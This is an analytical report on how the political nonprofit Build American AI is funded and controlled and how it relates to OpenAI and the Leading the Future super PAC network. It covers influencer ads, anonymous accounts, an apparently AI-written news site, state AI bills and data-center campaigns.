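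Some details don't fit this explanation well. Leamer wrote of "entities" and "corporate funders", words that more naturally describe companies than a married couple. His count of four funders doesn't match any public list. The launch release listed five backers, and only three of them had given to Leading the Future. Leamer also described the super PAC as the group's funder, but its one known gift accounts for almost none of the money that Build American AI later reported. He may have meant that Moffatt and Vlasto raise money for the nonprofit from donors who then give to it directly. In that case, the four funders could be donors who aren't named in any public record.

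Read literally, the May 3 text contradicts OpenAI's denials. The company has denied giving to 501(c)(4) groups in general and to Build American AI by name, and its May statement covered "any other support" as well as funding. That wording would be hard to reconcile with a payment through a trade association or another nonprofit, and no evidence of such a payment has appeared.

Loose wording by Leamer is the more likely explanation. He says the funders deal with Moffatt and Vlasto, so he may not have known exactly who made each donation. Still, the executive director of a nonprofit would normally know more about its funding than an outsider, and Transformer's article contains no correction from him. Neither Hunt nor OpenAI's spokeswoman suggested that the texts were fake. Build American AI could settle much of this by naming its donors publicly.

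The denials also concern only OpenAI and the Brockmans. They leave open whether Andreessen Horowitz has also given to the nonprofit. The firm declined to comment to Transformer.

### Chris Lehane and the founding of the network

OpenAI's claim of distance from the network is weaker on advice than on money. Transformer reported that Lehane was among the people who advised on creating Leading the Future, its partisan super PACs and Build American AI. OpenAI's spokeswoman gave a narrower account, saying that the organizers consulted him when "the PAC" was being set up in 2025 and that he has no current involvement.

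Other accounts also say Lehane was involved from the beginning. The watchdog group Revolving Door Project cites Wall Street Journal reporting that he took part in "initial conversations" about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. The Washington Times, in a summary taken from Wikipedia, says his talks before the launch were with Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz. Hashim and Irwin write that Brockman and Lehane "helped found" Leading the Future. The campaign group The Tech Oversight Project says that Brockman founded it and accuses OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role.

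Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe Lehane picked Vlasto as co-leader. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but the lack of a denial doesn't confirm it, and a belief among unnamed people is weak evidence. If the claim is true, an OpenAI executive chose one of the two people who, according to Leading the Future, now make all its decisions.

Revolving Door Project says Lehane's early role appears to contradict OpenAI's June 1 post. Both can be true, because OpenAI said in the present tense that it "does not direct" the super PAC, and Lehane's known advice dates from 2025. The May statement to Wired is harder to defend, because advice from the company's head of global affairs on setting up a political network would ordinarily count as "support" unless he gave it as a private citizen.

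OpenAI has not made clear whether he gave it personally or on the company's behalf. In the June 1 post, the company said that employees may advise political organizations in their own time and speak only for themselves when they do. But it used the phrase "personal capacity" for the Brockmans and did not mention Lehane. The distinction is easier to accept for Brockman, who was spending his own money, than for Lehane, whose job is politics and policy.

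The claim that OpenAI has not "been involved with" Build American AI has a similar problem. It holds if Lehane's advice concerned only the super PAC, but Transformer reported that the advice also covered the nonprofit, and the network announced its plans for both kinds of organization in the same release.

Lehane has since distanced himself from the network in interviews. He told WP Intelligence that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics", and told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way". He said he wanted to let Leading the Future be "their own independent outside thing".

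### Who makes the decisions

Leamer and Hunt disagree about OpenAI's money, but both put Moffatt and Vlasto at the top. Leamer placed them between the funders and his own group. Hunt said that the two men alone make the decisions, in a reply that had just referred to the network's 501(c)(4) organizations. If he meant those organizations too, then in denying OpenAI's influence he also conceded that the super PAC's leaders control Build American AI. Ecarma (2026), in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*, describes the nonprofit as run jointly by one Republican operative and one from Democratic circles, without naming either. The description fits Moffatt and Vlasto better than Leamer and Barclay.

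Such an arrangement would not in itself be improper. The ban on coordinating with candidates does not stop a super PAC and a nonprofit from sharing leaders. Build American AI's president and directors would remain legally responsible for the group, no matter who sets its strategy.

The funders' influence is harder to judge because "have a say" could mean anything from a regular phone call to a veto. Hunt's claim that Moffatt and Vlasto decide alone is compatible with the weaker meanings. Donors can express their views, and people who hope for more donations from them have good reason to listen.

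Some donors' behavior suggests that they do not control the details. Brockman said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending decisions, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Ten days after OpenAI's post, he told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and that he and his wife had no plans to give more. In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the operation at all. Donors who closely controlled a group would have had less to regret, but these donors also had reasons to distance themselves from a network that had become unpopular.

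Brockman's decision also shows that a donor can affect a super PAC without directing it. Leading the Future lost a second $25 million it expected from the couple, after months of objections from OpenAI employees who had no role in the super PAC. Some of those employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favors stricter AI rules. Their gifts are also personal, and nobody takes them to represent OpenAI's position. Brockman's seniority makes it harder for the public to separate his money from the company, but the denials cover only who paid, not whose interests a gift serves.

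## What its campaigns show about its ties to the super PAC

Nathan Leamer and the super PAC's spokesman have both said that Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto lead the network, and Build American AI's 2026 campaigns mostly support that account. An agency that recruited influencers for the nonprofit said it reported to Vlasto. The super PAC's leaders also gave reporters an updated count of the nonprofit's supporters. The campaigns are weaker evidence of what donors asked for, partly because vendors did much of the work.

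### The supporter list

Build American AI told Axios in February 2026 that it had built its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates" through online petitions and digital outreach, and that it wanted a million names by Memorial Day. Transformer later concluded from Google's and Meta's advertising data that most of the list appeared to come from ads asking people for their contact information. The ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by early March and had drawn 10 to 12 million views.

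The two accounts are compatible, since a petition people reach by clicking an ad is also digital outreach. If the ads produced all 500,000 names, each name cost $1.00 to $1.20, and about one in every 20 to 24 views led to a sign-up. That would be a very high rate for online advertising, so some of the names probably came from elsewhere. Transformer's figure is better evidence of what the group spent than of how many supporters the ads brought in.

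Neither account gives much evidence of how strongly these people support the group's policy. Joining took little more than entering contact details on a webpage, and the ads made different appeals. Besides the ambiguous call for Congress to act now, one asked viewers to "support President Trump's call for a national standard", and several opposed "state-by-state AI rules". Transformer accepted that plenty of the supporters were real people but found it hard to say how many, if any, were strongly committed. The number who called or wrote to Congress would be a better measure of commitment. Build American AI said supporters were doing both, but Axios's report gives no figures.

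Brad Carson of the rival group Public First Action called the list "vaporware", software that a company advertises but never delivers. He has an interest in saying so. Transformer pointed out that his group presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was then worth $380 billion.

Leading the Future's leaders later told the news outlet Punchbowl that the list had grown to nearly a million. They evidently regard the nonprofit's supporters as part of their own operation, but talking about the list is weaker evidence of control than deciding how to use it would be. Neither organization answered Transformer's questions about the campaign.

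### Paid influencers

In the spring of 2026, the influencer marketing agency SM4 invited Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers in politics, to join a campaign for Build American AI. She wrote about it for Wired instead. The press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), from the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the network, includes excerpts from her article. Agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 staffer told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". In the sample script, the speaker has just learned that China could obtain her children's personal data and take jobs from Americans. Several other creators confirmed to Lorenz that they had received similar offers.

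Some creators had already accepted. In early April, an influencer who posts about family and children's sports told her Instagram followers that AI helped her stay organized and that it was important to keep building it in the United States. Another, who posts about motherhood and has 412,000 followers, said that investing in American AI would help create jobs. Both labeled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI. Viewers therefore knew that someone had paid for the posts but could not connect them to a network funded by AI investors.

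That omission matters more because the campaign chose audiences that might well discount its message if they knew who had paid for it. The campaign began with left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle. According to a briefing document, Build American AI now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and men who post about lifestyle. The Tech Oversight Project says that a Republican operative answered Wired's request for comment, but the project's release doesn't include the answer.

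Lorenz also reported that the agency running the campaign "said they reported directly to Vlasto", according to Transformer. This is the most direct evidence from any of the campaigns about who directs them. If the agency was right, one of the super PAC's two leaders personally supervised a contractor working for the nonprofit. Vlasto, who spent his career in Democratic politics, would also have been the natural choice for a campaign aimed at the left.

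This evidence is limited because it is an agency's description of its own client, and "reported to" might mean anything from sending Vlasto updates to needing his approval for every script. But it matches what Leamer, the nonprofit's director, and Leading the Future's spokesman have said about who runs the network. The agency, Leamer and the spokesman had no common reason to exaggerate Vlasto's role.

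A later investigation found influencer posts aimed at the right, but the connection to Build American AI is much weaker. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on November 16, 2026, traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X. The links passed through a tracking address that the article ties to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for each click or sign-up. The article identified at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the posts did not disclose any payment, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

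Only one of the posts Model Republic described both disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI. That is reasonable evidence that the group used Urban Legend at least once, but it doesn't show that the group paid for the other campaigns, some of which probably had different clients. A common theme was that OpenAI and Anthropic were too "woke", an odd message for a network whose second-largest known donor is OpenAI's president.

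### Anonymous accounts and an AI-written news site

The network has twice blamed an outside vendor for work done under a false identity. The first case began with an email to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, from a "Michael Chen" who said he was a reporter for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Tyler Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was probably software. Johnston runs investigations for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes the AI industry. He ran all 94 of the site's articles through an AI detector, which classified 69 percent as entirely AI-written and 28 percent as partly AI-written. The site's public code also contained a form field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

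Johnston inferred from indirect evidence that Leading the Future "may be using" the site. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. The site's articles often favored interests on Novus's client list, which included Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm. About 15 percent of the articles were about AI and made arguments similar to the network's.

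Others have described Johnston's findings more confidently than he did. Obsolete wrote that he had caught Build American AI paying a contractor that used the AI reporters, and the Tech Oversight Project said that Leading the Future was "behind" the site. Leading the Future posted that it had not known about the site, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the relationship. This confirms that someone working for the network used Acutus, but the post doesn't name the vendor, explain what the vendor used the site for, or show that the network owned or created it.

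In June, Johnston and Lorenz connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear an AI catastrophe. The other, "John Doomer", posed as one of those people and sometimes used violent language. Obsolete quotes them describing a post that showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911", which the account published two weeks before an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People associated with the super PAC had blamed such attacks on the inflammatory language of AI's critics, at least some of which came from an account with ties to their own side.

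Within days of OpenAI's June 1 post, Build American AI acknowledged that one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts, Transformer reported. OpenAI had just called on political groups not to use "astroturfing", which means making a paid campaign look like a spontaneous popular one. Because of the acknowledgment, the link between the accounts and the group's vendor no longer rests on Johnston's word. Johnston is not a neutral investigator, and has said that the same political operation earlier used an anonymous account to attack him personally.

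It is still unclear who asked for the accounts. The vendor could have created them on its own initiative, or someone at the nonprofit or the super PAC could have approved them. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that almost the only people sharing the content were Jason Kwon of OpenAI and Leading the Future affiliates, including Vlasto. That suggests Vlasto saw the material and liked some of it, but it doesn't establish that either man knew who was writing it. The newsletter's headline goes further than the evidence in claiming that Leading the Future is funding "calls for violence".

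The two incidents happened within about six weeks of each other, and the network did not publicly name a vendor in either. At the least, its leaders were not supervising their contractors closely. If Moffatt and Vlasto make all the network's operational decisions, as its spokesman said that same month, they were responsible for choosing and overseeing the people who did this work.

### Illinois and New York

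Build American AI and Leading the Future both softened their position on state AI laws in 2026, soon after OpenAI did. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. After employees objected, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. Build American AI also endorsed SB 315, but only after it had passed. Around the same time, Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions of dollars to oppose Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors.

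The sequence could mean that the network follows OpenAI's lead. OpenAI had suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could become the model for a federal law, an approach that Chris Lehane called "reverse federalism". The network's new positions fit that plan better than they fit the views of Andreessen Horowitz, which has given the super PAC twice as much as the Brockmans. The firm has long argued against state AI laws, and the American Innovators Network, another group it backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. If Andreessen Horowitz, the largest known donor, dictated policy, Leading the Future and Build American AI would probably have opposed the two bills or stayed silent.

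But OpenAI's interests could have influenced Leading the Future even if the super PAC's leaders never spoke to anyone at the company. In early June, the super PAC was still expecting a second $25 million from the Brockmans, which gave it a reason to avoid positions that embarrassed OpenAI. The donation fell through despite the change of message.

Other explanations have little to do with donors. A group gives up little by endorsing a bill after it passes, because the endorsement can't affect the vote. New York's governor had already softened the RAISE Act, and the network may find similar state laws easier to accept if Congress might copy them.

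Public opinion gave it another reason. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project published a poll of voters in the districts of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the two House members behind the draft federal AI bill. Majorities in both districts opposed weakening state laws on chatbot safety and catastrophic risks. The group was campaigning against the bill, so the poll's wording may have favored that answer. Even so, a super PAC trying to elect friendly candidates would not want voters to see it as opposing popular safety laws.

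The most likely explanation combines these motives. OpenAI's change of position made it easier for the network to change too, and the network gave up little by doing so. But its election spending did not change in the same way. Transformer noted in June that the network had spent more than $18 million on campaign advertising and was still backing candidates who opposed strict AI regulation. The network seems to be trying to satisfy two important donors rather than obeying one, with friendlier statements that suit OpenAI's position and continued election spending that suits Andreessen Horowitz's.

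### Data centers and Building the Future

On August 31, 2026, Build American AI opened a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, at a difficult time for such a campaign. In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, had approved a permanent ban on data centers with 86 percent in favor. The Tech Oversight Project called it the first such ban in the country. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker had announced that on July 1 the state would stop processing new applications for data center tax incentives. Polling by the news outlet Heatmap showed support for data centers falling among voters of all political persuasions.

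That backlash helps explain why the group promised that companies would pay for the infrastructure they use. Pritzker made much the same demand, saying that data centers should "pay their fair share" for energy and water. The group conceded the most popular complaint about cost but still defended construction. The campaign also served the network's donors more directly than an argument about federal and state powers, since AI companies need data centers to train and run their models. That doesn't show that any donor asked for the campaign.

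In August, Build American AI announced a super PAC, Building the Future, to back candidates who favored data centers. This took the nonprofit from issue advertising into elections, which the network had until then left to its other super PACs. The announcement also reversed the roles of the previous year, when a super PAC had introduced the nonprofit.

Leading the Future already had a super PAC for each party, so the network did not need another one just to spend money on elections. A separate committee could attract donors who care more about construction or energy than AI regulation. It could also run advertisements about data centers without the Leading the Future name, which had become a liability for some candidates. Both reasons are plausible, but the network's spending so far doesn't show which one mattered.

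Building the Future had spent $2.51 million by December 1, much less than Think Big and American Mission. That is about 5 percent of the balance Build American AI reported in August, so the nonprofit could have paid for all of it and stayed far below the level of election spending that might threaten its tax status.

The committee's later filings should identify its immediate donors. Super PACs that file quarterly in an election year must also file a report 30 days after the general election. In 2026 that report was due December 3 and covers money received through November 23. If it lists Build American AI as the main donor, it would confirm that the nonprofit has begun to fund election spending. If the money came from Leading the Future or its donors, Building the Future would look more like another part of the existing network than a project of the nonprofit.
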